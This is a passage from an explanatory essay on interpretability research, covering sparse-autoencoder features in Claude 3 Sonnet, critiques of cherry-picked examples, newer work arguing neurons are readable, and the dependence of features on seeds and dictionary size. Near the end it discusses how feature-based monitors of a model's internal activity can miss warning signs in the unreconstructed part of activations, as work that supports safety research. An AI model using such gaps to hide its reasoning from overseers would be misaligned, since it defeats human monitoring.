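Some concepts have no feature whose sensitivity could be measured. Templeton and colleagues found none for about 40% of London's boroughs, even in the largest dictionary, although Sonnet could name dozens of streets in many boroughs. To look for a concept's feature, they gave Sonnet a prompt ending with the concept's name and took the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote a description of each, and a person judged whether any description specifically picked out the concept or part of it. For Richard Feynman, "mid-20th century physicists" would have failed, while "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would have barely passed.

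The 40% could be too high or too low. A borough's feature might have ranked sixth on the last token and gone unnoticed, much as a search by activation would have missed the Lakers feature on the question about Kobe Bryant. The person also judged features by descriptions a model had written, so a feature could count for a borough even if it didn't fire on most mentions of that borough.

In the smallest dictionary, a concept that appeared about once in a million tokens had an even chance of having a feature. In the largest, a concept needed to appear only about once in 12 million tokens. This threshold fell because, in all three dictionaries, it was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The team measured frequency by searching for a concept's name, which overcounts ambiguous words such as "lead".

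By this rule, capturing a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion live features, some 83 times as many as the largest one has. If learning each concept takes a fixed number of examples, the training data would also have to grow 83-fold. The computation needed for training is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the amount of data, so it would rise about 7,000-fold if the same share of features stayed alive. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding all the features with existing methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet.

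Anthropic's researchers could not tell whether a concept's frequency in the dictionary's training text or in Sonnet's own determines whether it gets a feature, because the two texts were very similar. A reply to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* by AIZI's co-author suggests that the dictionary's text matters. The co-author trained a dictionary only on chess data, using a language model that had received further training on chess, and found that all its features were about chess. Adding text about a rare subject might therefore be a more efficient way to obtain features for it than training a larger dictionary for everything.

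Chris Olah, one of the researchers on the Sonnet study, compared the features missing from the dictionary to dark matter in an essay Anthropic published in July 2024. The dictionary had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about individual coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which would imply at least a hundred times as many features. Most of a model's features might then be too rare for researchers ever to find.

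Sonnet can have information about a borough even if the dictionary has no feature for it. The dictionary may represent the borough through a combination of broader features, as with New York City. The information may also be in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Or it may be absent from the middle-layer activations on that token, since a model stores facts in its weights and may retrieve them in a later layer.

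The absence of a feature is therefore weak evidence about the model. A safety researcher who finds no feature for a dangerous subject cannot conclude that the model has learned nothing about it.

### How far chosen examples can mislead

Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that the four features were not a representative sample. They chose features with clear meanings, which made automatic scoring more reliable, and used them only to show that interpretable features exist.

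Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, nevertheless thought the study claimed too much. In *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024), a critique published the same day, he praised the experiments but described this style of research as "illustrative examples, streetlight demos, and cherry-picked proofs of concept". A streetlight demo is one done where success is easiest, like searching for lost keys under a lamp. Casper objected in particular to general statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", which a reader could take to mean that most features are interpretable.

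Casper published ten predictions about the study on 5 May and later judged that three had come true. He gave each prediction a probability $p$ and scored the study $1-p$ if it achieved the result and $-p$ if it did not. A study that met his expectations would score about zero. This one scored −0.74, a shortfall of less than one result out of ten, so his complaint is more about how Anthropic presented the work than about how little it achieved.

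Several readers defended the study in the comments on *EIS XIII*. They argued that it was important to learn whether the method works on a large model, and that independent researchers could not have run that experiment. One pointed out that Anthropic's researchers had acknowledged uncertainty about whether their methods capture what matters. Casper accepted some of these points but maintained that the steering examples did not show that the method was competitive. He wanted researchers to choose a set of changes to a model's behaviour in advance, make them with features, and compare the results with those of other methods. Wu and colleagues later made a comparison of this kind and found that simpler directions steered better than features.

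Cherry-picking is a stronger objection to the steering examples and the pictures, which the team chose by hand, than to the search for London boroughs. The team did not choose which boroughs were on the list, and it reported that about 40% of them had no feature.

Casper also criticised the study for not citing earlier work on misleading examples. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, an older Google language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through the model and looked at the ten sentences from each collection that most activated a neuron.

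Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each collection the researchers describe. Its strongest examples from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and bags. Someone who had seen only the Quora questions would have been confident in a wrong label. The researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

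Two people independently found a pattern in the strongest examples for 82% of the random directions, about the same as the 80% for neurons, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT grouping similar sentences together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours, so they have something in common even if the direction has no meaning. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the pattern changes between collections.

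This is a good reason to distrust a label that rests on only five excerpts, which is all an outside reader has for many of the labels in the Sonnet study. It is a weaker reason to doubt the bridge feature. The dictionaries were trained on more varied text than any of the four collections, and the feature also responded to photographs of the bridge and to translated text about it, and had the expected effect when the team increased its activation. A direction that appeared to represent the bridge in only one kind of text would be unlikely to pass all of these tests.

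Anthropic also published random samples. Each feature's page shows activations from different levels of strength, although AIZI complained that it doesn't indicate what share of all activations each level contains. A reader commenting on *I Am the Golden Gate Bridge*, a blog post about the demonstration, noted that the online catalogue includes 1,000 randomly selected features from each of the three dictionaries. These give a fairer impression of a typical feature than the famous ones do. But the pages show only text that activates a feature, so they don't show passages that the feature should have responded to but missed.

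## Are these features better units than single neurons, and would another dictionary find them?

Training a dictionary takes a lot of computing power, so Templeton and colleagues compared Sonnet's features with its neurons, which need no extra training. The residual stream has no neurons of its own, but every layer adds its neurons' output to it, so the dictionaries might only have rediscovered neurons from earlier layers. In that case, researchers could have studied those neurons directly, without a dictionary.

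### Features and neurons in Sonnet

The team calculated the correlation between the activations of a random subset of features from the 1M dictionary and those of every neuron in earlier layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, which means that a linear fit to any single neuron explained at most 9% of the feature's variation. The team also looked at the best-matching neurons for some random features and found almost no resemblance in meaning. The features did not correlate strongly with single entries of the residual stream either.

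Most features are therefore not copies of neurons. But a low correlation does not show that the neurons lack clear meanings. Suppose that in every 1,000 tokens, a feature for one bridge is active on 1 token, and a neuron for bridges in general is active on that token and 19 others. If both are either on or off, their correlation is only 0.22, even though the neuron has a clear meaning and is active whenever the feature is. A feature could also combine several neurons. If it were the sum of twelve independent neurons that vary equally, its correlation with each would be $1/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.29.

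The team compared the meanings of features and neurons in three further tests. In a random sample of 50 neurons and 50 features, the neurons seemed much harder to interpret and were typically active in several unrelated contexts. Claude 3 Opus also wrote explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons and used them to predict activations on text it had not seen, and its predictions were better for the features on average. Random features also scored higher for specificity than random neurons from the preceding layer, on the same 0-to-3 scale the team used for the bridge feature.

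These results are less likely to be cherry-picked than most of the study's, because the team chose both the features and the neurons at random. However, they apply to the smallest dictionary, and the bridge feature belongs to the largest. The comparison may also have favoured the features. A feature's activation is exactly zero on nearly every token, whereas many kinds of neuron activate weakly on most tokens, and these weak activations are the hardest to explain if a test includes them.

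None of the tests comparing features with neurons used translations or pictures, so the study does not show that features are more multilingual or more image-responsive than neurons. Readers could easily think it does, because it presents multilingual and image-responsive features as a main result and also reports that features did better than neurons. The published evidence does not rule out a Sonnet neuron that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge both in Korean and in photographs.

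### CLIP's neurons for people

Single neurons can also respond to the same concept in both images and text. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues described neurons in CLIP, OpenAI's model of images and text, that each responded to photographs and drawings of a particular person and to that person's written name. They found these neurons without training a dictionary.

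Three years before the Sonnet dictionary, CLIP already had single neurons that covered a concept in several formats. But CLIP was trained on pictures with captions, so a link between faces and names was to be expected, and the names were lettering inside images, not text tokens. The Sonnet result is surprising because the dictionary was trained only on text and still worked on image tokens.

To compare features and neurons fairly, researchers would draw both at random from the same part of Sonnet, describe each using English text, and test them on translated sentences and on photographs without lettering. They would also use the same rule for both to decide how strong an activation must be to count. Without the random draw, they would be comparing the most impressive features with ordinary neurons.

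### The argument that neurons were readable all along

The case against neurons weakened considerably in late 2026. Part of the reason is technical. Many recent language models use gated neurons, which calculate two weighted sums instead of one:

$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x})\times(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x}),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the neuron's input, and $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{u}$ are two lists of weights. The left-hand factor is the gate. If $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is 2, the gate is about 1.76, so the neuron's activation is about 5.3 when $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is 3 and about −5.3 when it is −3. If $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is −4, the gate is close to zero, and so is the activation.

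A neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so negative and positive activations push in opposite directions. A neuron might be strongly positive on texts about one subject and strongly negative on texts about another. It will seem polysemantic to someone who looks at both signs together, but each sign, or pole, may have a clear meaning when treated as a separate unit. Anthropic has not said whether Sonnet's neurons are gated, and Templeton and colleagues do not mention separating the poles.

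In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Estimates from 2023 were far lower. In Anthropic's one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Both the models and the tools differ between the older and newer work, so the increase does not measure a change in any one network.

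Cammarata rejects the idea that a network short of neurons packs unrelated concepts together. The evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, the image classifier with the neuron for cats and cars, with an improved architecture and at sizes spanning a 300-fold range. In the improved versions, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest that summarises an MIT Technology Review article about the essay, the cat and car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

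On this account, most of what remains is the growth of existing meanings. Cammarata describes a neuron that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain the original letters. Each step makes sense, and knowing the steps helps a researcher understand the neuron. But a neuron that responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself" is not strictly monosemantic. The 90% figure counts neurons with one main function and often some small related ones, so it does not mean that 90% of poles are strictly monosemantic.

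The figure also depends on where the line is drawn. One neuron responds to Donald Trump and, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. Sonnet's bridge feature has much the same pattern, with weak activations on similar bridges and other monuments. If fitting its strong activations is enough to justify the bridge feature's label, the labels for these neurons are justified too.

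Cammarata also notes that the figure depends on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing. If we count phrases rather than ideas, a neuron that responds to both idioms represents two things instead of one. The same choice affects any claim that a multilingual feature has a single meaning.

### Measuring what neurons do

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the argument more systematically on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which divides most of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only some experts for each token. The team first set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero on every token. This raised the model's average prediction loss by only 2.9%, so its predictions depended mostly on the strongest activations.

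They then traced what made each neuron activate and which later neurons used its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had one mode or one far more important than the rest. Modes are a better basis for labeling a neuron than a list of strongly activating texts, because two texts that look unrelated may involve the same computation.

Finally, AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and other models used them to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. This task was fairly easy because the passages where the neuron was inactive were random text. A passage about the Brooklyn Bridge would be a harder test than one about tax law for a neuron that responds to a different bridge. In a more demanding test, models used the descriptions to simulate the neurons' activations. The team removed a neuron and put the simulated activations in its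 place, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

Tigges and colleagues make a more cautious claim than the one in the title of Cammarata's essay. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and say only that a neuron's important activations have a few functions that a short description can cover.

Critics raised objections to both publications. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center argues that the field can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Hilton's point would hold even if every neuron had a clear label, since labels don't explain how millions of neurons produce an answer together.

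A more specific objection is that larger models can need more neurons per token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test of removing weak activations on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The test measured the share of neurons that a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. A researcher explaining one prediction therefore has more neurons to read in the larger model, even if each one is clear.

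Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token in Sonnet, which is much lower than the neuron counts, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The features describe the residual stream at one point and leave some of it out, whereas the neuron counts cover the whole model and were made with a limit on how much its predictions could worsen. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons and dictionary features on the task of finding the parts of a model that cause a particular answer. They found that neurons were as sparse as the features. This result depends on measuring the neurons' activations, not the vectors they output.

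It is also unclear how far these findings apply to the leading companies' own models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work on neurons but points out that nobody outside the companies knows whether the methods suit their undisclosed architectures, although at least some of the methods probably do. The same is true of Sonnet, for which the only published comparison is still the one from 2024.

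### What a neuron adds to the output

Most of these labels describe what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap instead asked what it adds to the model's output. In one of their examples, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is involved both when the model answers a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names John as the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John". An existing automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

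The neuron has a single function when judged by its output, even though its inputs make it look polysemantic. But that function is to produce a word, not to represent one person or idea, so a neuron can have a single function without having the kind of meaning that Anthropic claimed for the bridge feature. A neuron that promotes an English spelling may also have no role when the model writes the same name in Russian.

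Shone and Dunlap read the outputs with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each number in a result changes when each number in the input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many tokens to get one fixed way per layer of converting a vector into the words it promotes. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some tokens add enough noise to corrupt this average. Such errors could make a neuron's output look more or less coherent than it is.

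Besides using the lens, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to switch off many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Similarly, for the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge", several features in Sonnet each represented a different aspect of the bridge. Facts therefore seem to be spread across multiple neurons or features.

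A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested practical uses of single neurons, selected using their descriptions, the texts that activate them and the words they promote. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering. Successful steering with the bridge feature is therefore weak evidence that features are better units, because single neurons can also steer a model.

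### Neurons and the residual stream may differ

The newer findings don't necessarily contradict the reason for training dictionaries on Sonnet. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models pack extra concepts into the residual stream but not into their neurons. Compression is more necessary in the residual stream, which has fewer dimensions than a layer has neurons and must carry the results of every earlier layer. Superposition among the neurons as well would create too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit.

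If Linsefors is right, neurons are good units for describing what a layer computes, but a dictionary may still be needed to describe what the residual stream contains. For instance, neurons in ten layers, together with attention, may contribute to the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. Reading these neurons would explain where the direction came from. A feature would show that the direction is present halfway through the model, which perhaps no single neuron would show.

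The argument is still partly theoretical, and it applies only to models close to full capacity, because a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything. But it suggests that choosing between features and neurons often means choosing which of two different things to describe.

### A second dictionary trained from a different start

A model has one fixed set of neurons, but two dictionaries trained on it can contain different features. A dictionary's weights start as random numbers generated from a value called a seed. Changing the seed changes the starting weights, so training can produce a different set of features even when the model and text are the same.

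*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) cites Paulo and Belrose (2025), among others, for the finding that separately trained dictionaries disagree on most features, even when only the random seed differs. A feature that appears with one seed but not another partly reflects the training run. It may still describe a real pattern in the model, but there was another equally good description.

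How serious this is depends on how researchers match the features. Suppose one dictionary has a feature with direction (1, 0), and another divides the same material between two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Each of the two has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the first feature. If a match requires 0.9, the first feature has no match, even though the other two, when equally active, add up to exactly its direction. Two dictionaries can therefore differ in their individual features and still capture much of the same information in the activations.

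No published result shows whether a second 34-million-feature dictionary for Sonnet would have a Golden Gate Bridge feature, but there is reason to expect one. The existing feature was the most active on the translated sentences, so its direction accounts for a noticeable part of Sonnet's activations there, and a dictionary without it would need other features to reconstruct that part. A dictionary for Llama 3.1 also had a feature for a landmark, the Eiffel Tower. But the new feature might respond to a different range of inputs. It might include the Presidio, or a neighbouring feature might respond to the word "Bridge" instead, and either change might alter its response to pictures.

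The claim that dictionaries contain multilingual features is much better supported than a claim about any one feature. Researchers have found such features in Llama, Aya, Gemma and Claude 3.5 Haiku, using several kinds of dictionary, trained by different teams on different text. Another training run might give every one of these features different boundaries, but it is very unlikely that they all cross languages by chance.

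### One set of features for four models

Ognev and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training one dictionary for four small models (Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3), each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder because their residual streams differ, but all four share one numbered list of features. If feature 500 is active for a piece of text in one model, training encourages it to be active on the same text in the others.

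The models cut text into tokens differently, so the method first finds stretches of text whose token boundaries line up across all four. Each encoder then computes activations for the shared features. The method scales each model's set of activations to the same length so that no model dominates, adds the sets together, and keeps only the features with the highest totals active. Half of the time, it chooses the features using a single random model, which prepares the dictionary for use with one model at a time. The loss also rewards reconstructing each model's activations from another model's features.

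To see how evenly the models used a feature, the team counted the tokens $n_m$ on which each model $m$ selected it and calculated

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_m n_m\right)^2}{\sum_m n_m^2}$$

A feature that all four models select equally often scores 4, and one that only a single model selects scores 1. If the counts are 600, 200, 200 and 0, the score is about 2.3. Most features in the shared dictionary were close to 4.

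Sharing cost little accuracy when each model selected its features alone:

| Dictionary | Variance explained, mean of four models | Prediction ability recovered |
|---|---|---|
| A separate one for each model | 83.1% | 96.3% |
| One shared by all four | 80.3% | 95.7% |

The right-hand column shows how well a model predicts text when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces its activations. A score of 100% means the model predicts as well as normal, and 0% means it predicts as badly as when the average activation vector replaces every activation vector.

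The activations of a shared feature also correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as those of features from separate dictionaries that the team matched afterwards. The team could add a new model later by training only its encoder and decoder, while keeping the same features and their descriptions. This would save a lot of work, since descriptions of one model's neurons can't be reused directly for another model, and it is one reason some researchers still prefer dictionaries.

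The result is weaker evidence that features exist independently of the method, because the training rewarded agreement. It shows that one shared list of features can describe four models nearly as well as four separate lists, but not that four separate runs would produce that list. Ognev and colleagues claim only the first. But the training did not directly reward features for having the same meaning in each model, and their descriptions still transferred between models. If the models had organised their information in completely different ways, a shared list should have lost much more accuracy.

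Templeton and colleagues compared features with neurons, but not with features from an untrained copy of Sonnet. This complementary control would train a dictionary on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, but its activations still carry information about the text it receives, so a dictionary may recover recognisable patterns from them. A feature for a particular word could easily arise this way. If features from the trained and untrained copies received equally good explanations, the explanations would not be evidence of anything Sonnet had learned.

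This control would weaken some results more than others. There is no reason to expect a random network to give "мост" and "bridge" similar vectors, or to place a photograph near either of them. The multilingual and image responses are therefore better evidence of learning than a high score for an English label. Steering is also evidence of learning, since an untrained model could not have used the bridge feature to write about fog and tolls.

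### One San Francisco feature, or eleven

Even with the same model and training method, the features depend on the size of the dictionary. The 1M dictionary's single San Francisco feature split into two and then eleven features in the larger dictionaries, so one cannot determine how many basic San Francisco concepts Sonnet has by counting features.

An invented example shows why a larger dictionary splits a feature. Suppose texts about tourism in San Francisco have the vector (1, 0.3) and texts about its local politics have the vector (1, −0.3), with the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ at 0.6 as in the earlier worked example. The best activations give these losses:

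| Features available | Activation | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for San Francisco, along (1, 0) | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| One for tourism there and one for politics there | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

With two features, only one is active on each text, and its direction fits the text better. A large dictionary has enough features to make this improvement, but a small one may not.

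The model could still be using one direction for San Francisco and another for the subject of the text. A dictionary could match this by keeping the general feature and adding a small one for the subject. In this example, however, activating the small feature would increase the penalty by at least as much as it reduced the error, so it would stay off. Two specialised features give a lower loss even if the model itself combines a place with a subject.

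Templeton and colleagues wrote that some of their results could change if a dictionary grouped fine-grained concepts, such as those about AI or dishonesty, differently. They had not seen evidence of this, but their three dictionaries do group concepts about San Francisco in different ways.

Neurons can split too, as the car neurons in different versions of InceptionV1 show, but those versions were networks of different sizes, so the neurons themselves were coarser or finer. With a dictionary, the researcher chooses the size while the model stays the same. A statement such as "Sonnet has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge" is therefore incomplete unless it names the dictionary.

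The eleven features can still be useful. Someone studying tourism may need finer distinctions than someone who only wants to know whether a text mentions San Francisco, and both can find a dictionary that suits them. But the splitting counts against calling any of the features a basic unit, because a basic unit should not divide again whenever researchers train a larger dictionary.

### The part of the activations that features leave out

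A complete set of basic units should also account for everything in the activations. The Sonnet dictionaries explain at least 65% of the variance, which is one minus the squared error divided by the total squared distance of the vectors from their mean:

$$1-\frac{\sum\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\sum\|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}$$

Variance is measured in squared lengths, so if 35% of it is unexplained, the error is typically about 59% as long as the vector's distance from the mean ($\sqrt{0.35} \approx 0.59$).

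Some of the error comes from shrinkage, which occurs because the penalty tends to make activations too low. But shrinkage would have to be extreme to explain all of the error. If the features were at right angles and every activation came out 20% too low, only 4% of the variance would be missing. The rest of the error could come from concepts too rare to have features, curved surfaces that a few straight directions fit badly, and patterns that have no simple description.

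The separate dictionaries that Ognev and colleagues trained left out about 17% of the variance but reduced the models' prediction ability by less than 4% on the scale above. The share of variance missed therefore need not match the share of behaviour lost. The relationship may differ for Sonnet, and an average can hide rare cases in which the missing part determines the answer. Such cases matter for safety because a monitor that relies only on features would not detect a warning sign there. Lindsey writes that monitoring a model's internal activity has become more urgent because more of its reasoning may take place without appearing in its written output.

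Neurons have the advantage that their layer's contribution to the residual stream is exactly the sum of each neuron's activation times its output vector. But the residual stream also contains the original tokens and the output of attention, so neurons do not fully account for it either. A researcher who used only Sonnet's neurons could describe exactly what they contributed and still miss how attention carried information about a photograph of the bridge to the words of a question.
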